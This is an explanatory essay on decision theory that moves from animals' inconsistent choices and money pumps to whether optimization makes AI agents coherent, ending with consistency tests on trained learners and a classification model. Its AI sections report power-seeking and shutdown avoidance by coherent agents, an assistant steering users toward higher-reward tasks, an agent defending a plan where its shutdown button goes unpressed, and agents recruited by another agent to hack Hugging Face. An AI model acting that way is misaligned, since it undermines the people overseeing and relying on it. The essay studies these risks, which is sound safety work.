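*Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) distinguishes these examples by whether the chooser cares about the menu itself or uses it as evidence. The dinner guest cares about a feature of the menu, whether the apple is the last one. The person invited to tea cares about the acquaintance's habits, and the menu is only evidence of them. The menu is also evidence for a diner in a 1957 example by Luce and Raiffa, who orders fish when the choice is between fish and steak, but switches to steak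 on learning that the kitchen also has frog's legs. He trusts only a good restaurant to cook steak, and in his experience only good restaurants serve frog's legs.

We could tell the two kinds of case apart by giving the chooser the same information in another way. If a friend assures the diner that the restaurant is excellent, he should order steak whether or not frog's legs are on the menu. Information from a friend can't remove the inconsistency in the apple case, because the last apple would still be the last one.

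The animals in the models, like the diner, get information from the options available to them. The presence of food C is evidence that the habitat is rich, and an open field today is evidence that the winter bird will have a fallback tomorrow. An experimenter could mark rich habitats with a coloured light and then offer a forager A and B without C. If the forager has learned what the light means, it should take B whenever the light is on.

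### Trading with the forager

If the forager's cycle is only apparent, an honest trader shouldn't be able to turn it into a money pump. Suppose the forager is in a rich habitat with a piece of A, and a trader offers to swap foods, each time in return for a little energy. The forager swaps A for C, and then C for B. The trader needs one more swap, B for A, to complete the cycle, but the forager refuses because it prefers A to B only in a poor habitat. It has given up a little energy twice and now has a food worth two units more to it than A.

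If the habitat really did turn poor, the forager would pay to swap B for A, and would be right to. Habitats in the example last a long time, so the forager would normally eat many meals between changes, and the fees would buy it better meals.

A deceptive trader can do better by hiding C. A forager that judges only by what it can see will conclude that the habitat is poor and pay to swap B for A. When the trader brings C back out, the forager pays to swap A for C and then C for B, ending up with the food it started with. Given how much the forager values each food, the trader can charge almost two units for the first swap and almost one for each of the others, or nearly four units a round. The trick also works in a poor habitat if the trader brings some C along.

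This doesn't make the forager incoherent. False evidence can cost a coherent agent money too, as when someone buys a forged painting. But a forager that learns will soon detect the tampering. Suppose it starts out believing that there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone is tampering with C, and that C would appear or disappear between offers 1% of the time naturally but every time if someone were tampering. Each switch then multiplies the odds of tampering by 100. The odds are 100 to 1 against tampering after one switch, even after two, and 100 to 1 in favour after three. A forager with a fixed, inherited rule that C means a rich habitat would keep paying for as long as the trader kept switching C.

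### The price of finer descriptions

Redescribing the forager's options would prove nothing if the same method could make any behaviour look consistent. Three foods give four menus that offer a choice, namely the three pairs and the full set. A chooser that always picks the same item from a given menu can respond to these four menus in 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 ways. The number of these patterns that fit a ranking depends on what counts as a separate option.

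| Description of an option | Number of options | Patterns that fit a ranking, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| The food | 3 | 6 |
| The food, and whether C is present | 5 | 10 |
| The food and the whole menu | 9 | 24 |

The description that makes the forager's choices consistent therefore still rules out most patterns of choice. For example, a forager that chose B over C and C over A, but chose A when all three were available, would be inconsistent even if the description of each option included whether C was present. If the description includes the whole menu, however, no option appears on more than one menu. As Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out, violating the consistency conditions is then logically impossible.

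Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a similar argument about agents in general, in reply to the idea that advanced AI systems will maximize expected utility and must therefore pursue goals in a dangerous way. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains, for anything an agent does, some utility function ranks the resulting history above every other. For example, a creature that only twitches on the ground maximizes a function that equals 1 if it does what it in fact does in each situation, and 0 otherwise. So we can't predict what an agent will do from knowing only that it maximizes some utility function.

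Money pumps have the same problem. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline hasn't necessarily pumped her for money, because she may have wanted to visit Paris and come back. Likewise, the coffee drinker who pays thirty cents and ends up with her original cup may have wanted to make three trades.

Grace nevertheless thinks Shah's argument proves less than people suppose, because coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs an agent actually has, not on whether an observer can find a utility function that fits its behaviour (*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, 2021). Suppose an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user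 now pays an extra dollar a week for classes she can't attend. If the program just likes accepting offers, it has done well. But if it wants her to have a good membership and more money, and weighs these differently from one offer to the next, it is incoherent and has wasted her money.

Grace also compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The second couple will probably settle their argument and drive off. She expects incoherent agents to have a similar reason to change. An agent that really values red balls more on Tuesdays has no such reason, because its preferences don't conflict.

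Commenting on the LessWrong version of Grace's essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that nobody has explained what an agent's inner preferences are. Grace suggests that they tend to produce actions favouring certain outcomes in many circumstances, but this again defines them by behaviour. Ngo compared utility to a video game character's health points. Health points are related to real health, and doctors might even use a similar score to decide which patients to treat first, but such a score wouldn't help anyone design an artificial liver.

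Shah replied that he accepts the argument for agents that already care about fairly simple things, but he denies that intelligence by itself implies that an agent cares about anything. He and Grace agreed on most of this, although neither was sure how strongly an agent with weak or conflicting goals would tend to become more coherent.

### Which differences count

Filipović's *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* discusses John Broome's warning that redescribing outcomes to save transitivity can leave it with no content. Broome's example is Maurice, who has cyclic preferences: he prefers Rome to mountaineering, staying at home to Rome, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice could say that staying at home is cowardly if he has just turned down a climb, but not if he has turned down Rome. Staying at home then counts as two different outcomes, one better than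 Rome and the other worse than mountaineering, so his preferences no longer form a cycle.

Broome's solution is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Avoiding cowardice might qualify, but the day of the week normally wouldn't. This gives transitivity some content again, but only by relying on a judgement about which preferences are rational. That fits Sen's view that consistency always depends on something external to choice.

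For animals, fitness can take the place of that judgement. Two options count as different if they are likely to affect the animal's survival or reproduction differently. C's presence counts because it doubles what the forager can get in ten minutes, while a feeder's colour counts only if it predicts something that affects fitness. Ngo's objection is also less of a problem here, because biologists can measure energy intake and survival without first inferring an animal's preferences from its choices.

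Even so, a biologist who looks hard enough can usually think of some difference that might affect fitness. Vasconcelos and colleagues defend using deviations from optimality models to build better models. That is reasonable if the revised model also predicts something new. The hunger explanation of the starlings' decoy effect predicted that free food would change the birds' preferences even without decoys, and Schuck-Paim and colleagues found that it did.

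### Sorting the mechanisms

If we describe outcomes by their effects on fitness, most of the inconsistencies fall into three groups. The first group is apparent violations, which would be worthwhile even for a chooser with perfect senses and unlimited computation. The second is violations under limits, which would not be worthwhile for such a chooser. The third is errors outside the home environment, which come from a policy that works where it evolved but does worse in the laboratory.

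| Inconsistent choice | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Starlings' preferences shift with the decoy they trained with | Apparent violation | The decoys left them more or less hungry |
| A bird sometimes visits the poorer feeder | Apparent violation | The visit also provides information |
| The winter bird leaves the orchard for the hedge when the field opens | Apparent violation | The field is a fallback for tomorrow |
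| The forager's choices among A, B and C form a cycle | Apparent violation | Time is worth more when C is present |
| An employer who uses selective integration has a cycle among job candidates | Violation under limits | The rule protects her totals from late noise |
| Frogs and gamblers respond to decoys | Violation under limits | Decoys help when other information is poor |
| A bird that can't sense its reserves uses the frozen pond to decide where to feed | Violation under limits | The pond serves as a coin flip |
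| Starlings prefer the key they learned when hungry, even if it is slower | Error outside the home environment | Hunger no longer indicates which food is best |
| Rats slow down after their reward shrinks | Error outside the home environment | Waiting won't bring better conditions |
| Starlings choose a 20% chance of food over a 50% chance | Error outside the home environment | They can't leave when they get bad news |

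The frog and the forager both use one option as evidence about others, but they belong in different groups because perfect senses would stop only the frog's preferences from reversing. With perfect hearing, she could identify the best male without the decoy's help, while the forager would still eat A in poor habitats and B in rich ones.

The groups also differ in how easily a trader could exploit them. To exploit the forager, a trader has to deceive it, but the employer will pay to swap candidate B for A, A for C, and C for B even if she has accurate scores for all three. She might stop once she noticed she was back to her original candidate. The rule can still be the best one for her if her additions are noisy and she seldom meets such a trader.

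The same policy can belong to different groups in different settings. Treating C as a sign of a rich habitat produces an apparent violation in the wild, but an error when a trader is hiding C. The explanations of the laboratory errors are also less certain than they appear in the table. For example, rats don't share the starlings' preference for early information, and state-dependent valuation did worse than a simpler rule in the environment that was supposed to favour it.

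Some cases don't clearly belong in any of the groups. Cohen and colleagues trace the worms' reversals to neurons that detect several odours. This looks like a violation under limits, but they haven't shown that this wiring is the best a worm could have with so few neurons. The wallabies that seemed to choose at random among three foods may have made a mistake. Nobody has yet found a benefit, either in the experiment or in the wild, that would explain the gray jays' near-cycle.

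## Whether optimization pressure makes AI agents coherent

Natural selection has left many animals with inconsistent preferences, yet some writers on AI safety expect optimization to make advanced AI agents coherent. Much of the interest in this question comes from a worry that coherent agents might seek power. An agent that pursued one goal in every situation might try to secure money, computing time and its own continued operation against its makers' wishes, because these are useful for almost any goal. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites mathematical results showing that expected-utility maximizers seek power and avoid shutdown for a wide range of utility functions.

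### The argument for coherence

The AI researchers Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the main argument, Omohundro in papers from 2007 and 2008 and Yudkowsky in essays such as Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. The philosopher Adam Bales gives roughly the following version in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023).

1. If an agent violates any axiom of the utility theorem, someone can offer it a series of trades that leaves it with a sure loss.
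2. Advanced AI agents will not accept sure losses.
3. So advanced AI agents will satisfy the axioms, which makes them coherent.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives an evolutionary version of the argument. Agents that pay to trade in circles end up poorer, so competition may favour agents that behave like maximizers even if nobody designed them that way. Knowing that agents behave like maximizers would still tell us little about what they do unless we also knew what they wanted, because, as Shah pointed out, any behaviour fits some utility function.

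Incoherence also has to cause some actual change in the agent or its successors. Grace describes three ways this could happen:

- the agent reforms its own preferences
- its makers, or the process that trains it, select for coherence
- coherent agents win in competition with incoherent ones.

AI Impacts lists four conditions for an agent to correct its own inconsistent preferences. For example, a coffee drinker who pays thirty cents to get back the cup she started with would have to notice the pattern, face likely losses large enough to bother her, want to change her tastes because of those losses, and be able to change them.

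Training can make an agent more coherent even if the agent never notices its own inconsistencies. But it only discourages inconsistencies that lower the agent's score. If an agent would trade A for B, B for C and C for A, but never gets more than two of these offers in training, the inconsistency may not lower its score.

Grace points out that incoherent agents tend to waste effort, which can put them at a disadvantage against competitors. A company that rotates three chief executives might try to expand into textiles one week and cut everything outside its main business the next. A rival with one plan would probably get further. Grace therefore expects coherence to make agents more forceful on average, but doesn't know how strong the pressure toward coherence is. It hasn't been strong enough to make people coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, since many people still violate independence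 when choosing between gambles for millions of dollars.

### Do incoherent agents face sure losses?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that there are no coherence theorems, meaning theorems that show an agent must maximize expected utility or accept avoidable losses. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about losses. Connecting its axioms with losses requires money pumps, which rely on assumptions about how the agent chooses.

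For continuity, Gustafsson found only something close to a money pump. Bales describes an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk, and so on without end. These payments may be unwise, but each one lowers the agent's risk, so its loss isn't guaranteed. An AI system could behave like this if its designers made it treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. Bales doubts that a swindler could easily exploit such a system by promising an infinite benefit for £100, because the system would consider whether the £100 could do more good elsewhere.

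Completeness matters more, because Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume it. Suppose an agent prefers a good apple to a bruised one but can't compare either with an orange. It might swap the good apple for the orange and then the orange for the bruised apple. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it ends up with a worse apple than it started with.

But the agent doesn't have to make both swaps. Thornley suggests a simple policy of never taking an option that is worse than one already turned down. An agent that has given up the good apple will then refuse the bruised one and keep the orange. It loses nothing by its own preferences, because it didn't prefer the bruised apple to the orange.

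Gustafsson objects that the agent has no reason to follow this policy when the second offer comes, because the good apple is no longer available and the bruised apple is no worse than any remaining option. This may be a good objection to a claim about what rationality requires. But Thornley wants to predict what advanced AI systems will do, and a trained agent can follow the policy without a reason at every step, as long as it has a habit that works and remembers what it has turned down. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness is a good guide to AI behaviour, but doesn't argue for this.

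Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turns the policy into a general rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality, which extends a rule from Richard Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). The agent compares whole plans and sets aside any that are worse than another available plan. It then picks any remaining plan that wasn't worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier stage. Petersen proved that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty.

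The proof requires that the agent's preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. So it applies to an agent that can't compare apples with oranges, but not to one that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples.

Another worry is that the rule might gradually make the agent's preferences complete. After giving up the good apple, the agent acts as though it preferred the orange to the bruised apple. Petersen showed that this effect is limited, even for an agent that doesn't know what choices lie ahead. Its preferences can become more complete only if new options appear, and even then there will always be sets of options among which it has no preference.

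Petersen also distinguishes having a preference from having made a choice. A hungry and thirsty mule may be unable to compare hay with water. Once it starts walking toward one, we can predict which it will reach, but that doesn't mean it preferred that one at the start.

A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the agent would still pick a plan when it is turned on, and from then on behave as if its preferences were complete. The objection doesn't affect the result about losses, but it matters for Thornley's wider aim of building agents that let people shut them down. Thornley hopes that an agent with no preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed will leave the button alone. If the agent can settle on a plan in which nobody presses the button, and then defend that plan, its lack of preference may not help much.

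Deliberate rules can also lead an agent to violate independence. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes training AI systems with absolute constraints, such as one against killing, that no benefit can override. To act at all, such a system has to ignore very small risks of breaking a rule. In Barrington's example, Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is aiming a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded.

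| | Loaded chamber (1%) | Empty chamber (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ronnie pulls the trigger | Amber dies | Amber gets a fright |
| Ronnie doesn't pull | Many other people die | Nothing happens |

If Ronnie knew that the chamber was loaded, his duty would stop him from pulling the trigger. If he knew that it was empty, he would have no reason to pull. But if he doesn't know, and a 1% risk is small enough to ignore, he should pull, because he may save many lives. He would therefore pay someone not to tell him which chamber is loaded. Barrington nevertheless argues that environmental pressure wouldn't turn such systems into maximizers. That seems plausible for rules that rarely apply, since few people will have the chance to charge for withholding information.

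### Will advanced agents avoid every sure loss?

The case for the second premise is that developers will put enormous effort into making AI systems competent, and that accepting sure losses is incompetent. Bales agrees that this effort will probably make systems harder to exploit, but doubts that it will remove every weakness.

Company boards are one reason to doubt that optimization pressure makes agents coherent. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each can have transitive preferences, but their majority votes form a cycle. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote. Either outsiders rarely exploit such cycles or majority voting has advantages that make up for them. Bales adds that people violate the axioms in many ways while many animals roughly satisfy them, so intelligence might make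 agents *more* exploitable, though the evidence from frogs and worms makes that generalization shaky.

Being immune to money pumps also has limited benefits. To exploit a cycle in an agent's preferences, someone has to know about it, want to use it and have the right goods to trade. An agent without cycles can still lose money to people who lie to it, threaten it or know more about the stock market.

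Competition can also make money pumps harder to run. If several traders wanted to sell the coffee drinker her next cup, they would undercut one another's fees. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work showing that competitive markets protect people whose preferences don't fit expected utility theory, and that such preferences can be evolutionarily stable.

Coherence also has drawbacks. Making an agent's preferences consistent takes effort that developers could otherwise put into teaching it finance. Coherence can also require an impractical amount of computation. Suppose an agent can buy any combination of 40 items. It can consider them one at a time if the value of each doesn't depend on the others, but if their values interact, as those of a torch and batteries do, it has about a trillion combinations to compare.

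Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a result by Modibo Camara about how hard it is to compute consistent choices. An agent can do this in a reasonable time for some simple kinds of utility function, but not for many others. In those harder cases, it can either approximately maximize its utility function and violate the axioms, or satisfy the axioms and do badly by its original utility function. A computationally limited agent in this position may therefore be better off incoherent.

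An agent can compute less by ignoring details, but then it may miss something important. Bales accepts that some practical methods may come close to maximizing expected utility, so he treats the need for computation as a real problem but not a decisive objection.

Bales raises another difficulty for Grace's idea that agents might reform themselves. Suppose an AI agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is training a successor. To make the successor transitive, the agent has to leave out one of these preferences. If the successor instead prefers A to C, it will sometimes give up resources to get A rather than C. The original agent prefers C to A, so it considers that trade worse than useless. An incoherent agent may therefore have a reason not to build a coherent successor.

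This leaves a weaker claim, that optimization will push AI agents toward coherence in situations they often meet, and most strongly where others are likely to exploit them. An agent that deals mainly with people might be consistent enough that no person can find a way to use it as a money pump, but still have cycles in its preferences that nobody discovers.

### A committee that can't be money-pumped

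If some inconsistency survives, the agent might resemble the committee that Wentworth (2019) proposed as a model of agents in *Why Subagents?*, where each member has its own utility function and can veto any change.

Suppose one member wants pepperoni on the pizza and doesn't care about mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. If they start with plain cheese, they will accept either topping, and they will trade a pizza with one topping for a pizza with both. But they will never swap one topping for the other, because one of them would object. If nobody offers them both toppings, they keep whichever they got first.

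A trader can't take money from this committee through a cycle of trades. The committee accepts only trades that lower neither member's utility, so if both members care about money, no series of trades can return them to their original pizza with less money. Yet no utility function over pizzas describes their choices. Giving pepperoni and mushroom equal utility wouldn't work, because an indifferent committee would trade either one for the other plus a cent. Wentworth showed that for any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options, there is a committee of this kind that represents them.

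The committee's choices are path-dependent, meaning they depend on how it reached its current state. In another of Wentworth's examples, a traveller prefers New York to Boston if she came from Washington, and Boston to New York if she came from Philadelphia. We can remove the apparent conflict by treating "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia" as different options, as with food A in rich and poor habitats. But she can't switch directly between these two options, so she has no way to show which she prefers.

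Wentworth's main real-world example was financial markets. He considered them about as hard to exploit as anything we know of, but thought they have no single utility function. Traders' wealth depends on their past trades, and richer traders have more influence over what the market does next, so two markets with the same prices today can respond differently to the same offer tomorrow.

### Contracts between the members

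Wentworth later changed his mind, after the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued that path-dependent agents miss out on sure gains. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* distinguishes between avoiding losing money in a circle of trades and taking the improvements that are available. The committee does the first but not necessarily the second.

*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) illustrates this with two people, David and John, who share a pizza. The first two columns of numbers below are the utilities from the paper. To see what a contract can do, suppose the pair start with plain cheese and receive three offers, each equally likely to be mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy or sausage. They swap only if both agree. The last two columns show how many evenings out of 64, on average, end with each pizza.

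| Pizza | David's utility | John's utility | Evenings without a contract | Evenings with a contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 14 | 17 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 37 | 37 |

Without a contract, John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so they would gain if they could trade some mushroom evenings for pepperoni ones.

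They can do this by agreeing in advance to give up some vetoes. John agrees to always accept anchovy in place of mushroom. In return, David agrees to roll a die and, on a 1, 2, 3 or 4, to accept pepperoni in place of anchovy for the rest of the evening. With these odds, the number of anchovy evenings stays the same and three mushroom evenings in every 64 become pepperoni evenings, so both do better on average.

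The contract also makes the pair coherent in Wentworth and Lorell's sense. If David gives up his veto, they rank sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. If he keeps it, pepperoni and anchovy tie for second. Each case has a single utility function that describes their swaps, but they don't know which function applies until David has rolled the die. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with incomplete preferences of this kind have an incentive to complete them.

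The strength of that incentive depends on the circumstances. David and John have to be able to keep their promises and to agree about how likely each offer is. If John expects far more offers of anchovy than David does, they may not find odds that suit them both. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance between the members might solve this problem, but leave the details open.

Foresight causes a further problem for the argument. Thornley points out that if David and John know pepperoni is coming, they can accept anchovy for now and swap it later, without a contract. If they can't foresee it, they won't realize they have missed anything, so they will have no reason to reform.

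But Wentworth and Lorell note that a designer, evolution or a training process could set a short-sighted agent's preferences in advance. Selection in training therefore fits this argument better than Grace's other two routes to coherence. It can work without foresight, as long as agents with more complete preferences score higher.

### History and limited computation

Training can also *favour* path-dependence, because an agent often can't see everything that matters to its choice. Suppose a hospital delivery robot must pick one of two corridors. The left one is 20 metres long but closed at the far end half the time, and the right one is 50 metres long and always open. If the robot finds the left one closed, it has to come back and take the right one, travelling 90 metres in total. A sign at the hospital entrance shows whether the left corridor is open, but the robot can't see it from the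 junction.

| Policy | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Always go left | 55 metres |
| Always go right | 50 metres |
| Go by what the sign showed earlier | 35 metres |

The best policy sends the robot left on some trips and right on others, although the robot sees the same junction each time. An observer who recorded only the junction might think the robot's choices were inconsistent. Levine therefore defines a policy under partial information as a rule that selects the next action from the whole history of the agent's observations and actions.

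Instead of storing that whole history, an ideal agent can keep a belief, a probability for each possible state of the world. To update it, the agent predicts how the world may have changed since its last action, then adjusts the prediction to fit the new observation. If two histories lead to the same belief, the same choice is best after both. The robot's path-dependence looks inconsistent only when we leave its belief out of the description of its choices.

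Real agents have to approximate. A hospital with 30 corridors, each either open or closed, has more than a billion possible combinations to keep track of. Levine describes agents that instead choose the closest belief from a simpler set. Such an agent might form different beliefs, and so make different choices, after seeing the same signs in a different order. This would be a violation under limits, like the employer's cycle among job candidates.

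Limited computation can also make the best goal for an agent differ from its designer's goal. The AI researchers Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto argued that a designer should look for the reward that makes the agent perform best, which isn't always a direct measure of performance. An agent with limited foresight may do better if the designer directly rewards some of the steps that lead to the goal, whereas one with unlimited foresight can work out those steps for itself.

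Suppose a designer wants a robot to collect coins. At each step, the robot can pick up one loose coin, open a box or, if it has just opened a box, take the five coins inside. The robot looks only one step ahead. If the designer rewards only coins, the robot will always pick up a loose coin, because opening a box doesn't yield anything immediately, and it will collect one coin per step. If the designer adds a reward worth two coins for opening a box, the robot will open one, take the five coins and move on to the next box, collecting an average of 2.5 coins per step.

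By the designer's standard, the robot overvalues opening boxes. But if the designer corrected its reward without also giving it more foresight, it would collect 60% less. A robot that could look two steps ahead would open the boxes just for the coins.

Levine describes a similar shortcut for information. An ideal maximizer values information only because it leads to better decisions later, and working out how much better takes a lot of planning. In active inference, a theory from neuroscience, an agent looks one step ahead and values information for its own sake. Levine describes this as a substitute for planning that takes less computation. Such a shortcut can go wrong when the information is useless, as it did for the starlings that chose a 20% chance of food over a 50% chance.

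### Values that depend on the situation

Some researchers doubt that training produces anything like a single goal. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* defends Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory, which holds that a value is something that influences decisions in particular contexts, and that training strengthens the influences that lead to reward. For example, someone might care about her dog when she sees it at the door and about her career when she is at work, without having a fixed rate at which she would trade one for the other.

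Mammals offer some support for this. Play, fear and friendship helped their ancestors reproduce, but mammals seem to value play and friendship for their own sake instead of working out how they affect reproduction. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) adds that having many values makes planning easier. There are astronomically many ways to pursue a distant goal, and an agent with a mixture of values can concentrate on the kinds of steps that worked in the past. The paper argues that intelligent AI agents will have to be similarly flexible, and notes that the text they are trained on already expresses many different human goals.

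Neither point proves that AI agents will stay this way. Evolution worked on animals that couldn't redesign themselves, and the text an AI system learns from includes plenty of single-minded characters. One commenter on *Contra “Strong Coherence”* suggested that agents will resolve the conflicts they care about most, but won't want to become maximizers in every situation, because that would mean giving up values they now have. Another replied that such agents could still build a maximizer, for example by putting a planning system in a loop that scores every plan against a fixed goal.

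Having many values doesn't make an agent safe, either. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers AI systems that run on competing rules of thumb instead of one goal. Training keeps those rules because they are useful, and acquiring money or influence is often useful, so a system could learn to seek power without being coherent. The case for worrying about powerful AI agents is weaker without the coherence argument, but doesn't depend on it entirely.

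Values that depend on context can also fit a single utility function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider an AI assistant whose reward depends on the task its user has given it. Suppose it gets a reward of 10 for summarizing an email and 2 for fixing a program. If it maximizes its total reward, it has a reason to persuade the user to ask for summaries. They suggest removing this reason by giving the assistant complete preferences within each task but none between tasks. It would then try to do whatever the user asked, with no reason to influence which task that was. They say it isn't yet clear how to build such preferences into a system at scale.

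How developers collect training data may make gaps in preferences hard to preserve. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models a person who has two utility functions, ν₁ and ν₂, and has to choose between options x and y even though she finds them incomparable. She tries to go by a weighted average of the two, but her choice is noisy, with a variability of

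τ · |(ν₁(x) − ν₁(y)) − (ν₂(x) − ν₂(y))|.

Her choice gets noisier as the two utility functions disagree more about x and y. Suppose she weights them equally and τ is 0.5. If x is better by 1 on both, there is no noise and she always chooses x. If x is better by 3 on one and worse by 1 on the other, its average advantage is still 1, but the variability is 2. With normally distributed noise, she chooses x 69% of the time.

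An AI system that learned from a person's choices might conclude that she slightly prefers one option to another when she can't compare them. The system would then have a complete preference that came from how someone asked the question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that such a system might steer people toward certain careers or forms of society before they have worked out what they want.

### When deployment differs from training

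Training can remove only the mistakes that an agent makes during training. Bales notes that we should expect AI systems to act most like expected-utility maximizers in environments similar to their training environments. In other environments, they may be much easier to exploit.

Even a policy that training has made coherent can do badly when circumstances change. The contract between David and John benefits them both because of how often each offer comes. If they now start every evening with an anchovy pizza and receive only offers of pepperoni, John gains from the contract and David loses. They still follow one utility function, but it is no longer a good compromise between them.

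This problem is hard to avoid when a system is trained in a simulation because, as Barrington points out, no simulation captures every relevant feature of the world. He suggests absolute constraints as a safeguard, since a rule against an extremely harmful act might still hold even if the system has learned everything else wrong. But the rule must also hold after the same change of environment, and a system might find loopholes in it.

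An agent can also acquire goals after training. Levine recounts an incident from July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. They got the goal from another AI agent. The incident suggests that knowing what an agent's developers rewarded may not be enough to predict what it will pursue, though it doesn't show whether the agents' preferences were coherent.

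Levine also warns against assuming that an agent will seek the reward it trained on. The agent may learn to pursue something that accompanied reward in training but later does not. If someone moves the coin-collecting robot to a place where all the boxes are empty, it still, in effect, values opening a box at two coins and picking up a loose coin at only one. It therefore opens one empty box after another and never collects anything, while a robot with the designer's goal would pick up a coin at every step.

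Telling the robot that the boxes are empty wouldn't help, because it now values opening them whatever is inside. Looking further ahead wouldn't help either, because the robot would only see more boxes to open. The robot is coherent and would pass any test for cycles or money pumps.

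## Tests of consistency in trained agents and language models

The coin-collecting robot is consistent but does badly in its new surroundings. Researchers have also trained an agent that does well because of a habit that makes its choices inconsistent.

### A learner that uses decoys

In *Implications of Human Irrationality for Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chang and Howes (2020) turned Howes and colleagues' earlier model of people's responses to decoys into a task for a reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

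The learner faces three gambles at a time, each with a prize and a chance of winning it. It can't see these numbers directly, but it can pay for two kinds of information:

- A calculation estimates one gamble's average payoff, with a random error.
- A comparison indicates which of two gambles has the bigger prize, or which has the better odds, but sometimes gives a random answer.

When the learner is ready, it picks one of the three gambles. It gains 10 points if that gamble has the highest average payoff and loses 10 if it doesn't. In the version that Chen and colleagues fitted to people's choices, the learner also lost 0.1 points for each calculation and 0.01 for each comparison. Because a right choice is worth 20 points more than a wrong one, a calculation increases the learner's expected score if it raises the chance of a right choice by more than half a percentage point.

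Chen and colleagues compared this learner with one that could only calculate and one that could only compare. Picking gambles at random would give an average payoff of about 9.8, and always picking the best would give 16.29. All three learners came close to that maximum without noise, but when noise was added, the learner that could both calculate and compare got the highest payoff at every noise level.

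The learner also came to respond to decoys, although nobody had trained it to. When two gambles had equal average payoffs and a third, the decoy, was worse than one of them in both prize and odds, the learner favoured that one. A decoy that favoured neither gamble had no effect. A later version of the paper, *Apparently Irrational Choice as Optimal Sequential Decision Making* (2021), reports that the learner usually began by calculating payoffs. On its fourth step, it made a comparison on 92% of decoy problems but only 20% of random ones, probably because calculations alone couldn't separate two equally good gambles.

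The learner did better because it had more information, and the reversals were a by-product. It could do everything the calculating learner could and also make comparisons, so with enough training it should never do worse. The reversals did not hurt its performance because the two main gambles were equally good.

Noisier calculations made the decoy effect stronger, while noisier comparisons made it weaker. A higher penalty for computation also weakened the effect, because the learner gathered less information before choosing. This complicates the idea that more capable agents will be more consistent. More accurate calculations would make this learner harder to sway with decoys, but a lower penalty for computation would make it easier to sway, because it could make more comparisons.

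Other learners can develop context effects without comparing prizes or odds. In a 2019 model by Spektor and colleagues, the chooser has to learn the options' values over many trials. Context affects its choices because it compares the results it gets from similar options.

### Judging options together or separately

A commercial AI model shows a similar trade-off between consistency and accuracy. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested the model, Jev, which sorts texts into categories. For example, given a bank customer's message and a list of possible topics, Jev returns a probability for each topic.

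The researchers measured the odds between the right answer and the strongest wrong answer, then added a third option. Under the constant-ratio rule, those odds shouldn't change. But every kind of added option changed them by more than Jev's normal variation between runs. Even an unrelated news topic, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, typically shifted the odds by enough to turn 50–50 into 55–45. A paraphrase of the wrong answer shifted them by up to enough to turn 50–50 into about 63–37.

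Some of this inconsistency is sensible. When the paraphrase was added to the list, the right answer's probability fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%, whereas the constant-ratio rule predicts a fall to about 49%. The paraphrase took most of its share from the wrong answer, just as green apples take most of theirs from red ones. A model that followed the rule would assign less probability to the right answer whenever someone added a new wording of a wrong one.

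Unrelated topics, by contrast, shouldn't affect the odds at all. Jev's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 81.4% when the researchers lengthened the list from 2 options to 255 using mostly unrelated labels.

Rajput and colleagues made Jev almost perfectly consistent by asking it a separate yes-or-no question about each option, but it then picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often. With 128 options, its accuracy was 69.3% when it judged them separately and 84.9% when it judged them together.

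They also ran two other models on the harder cases, where the right answer had a serious rival.

| Model | How it judges options | Typical shift from one added option, starting from 50–50 | Accuracy with 2 options | Accuracy with 255 options, mostly unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
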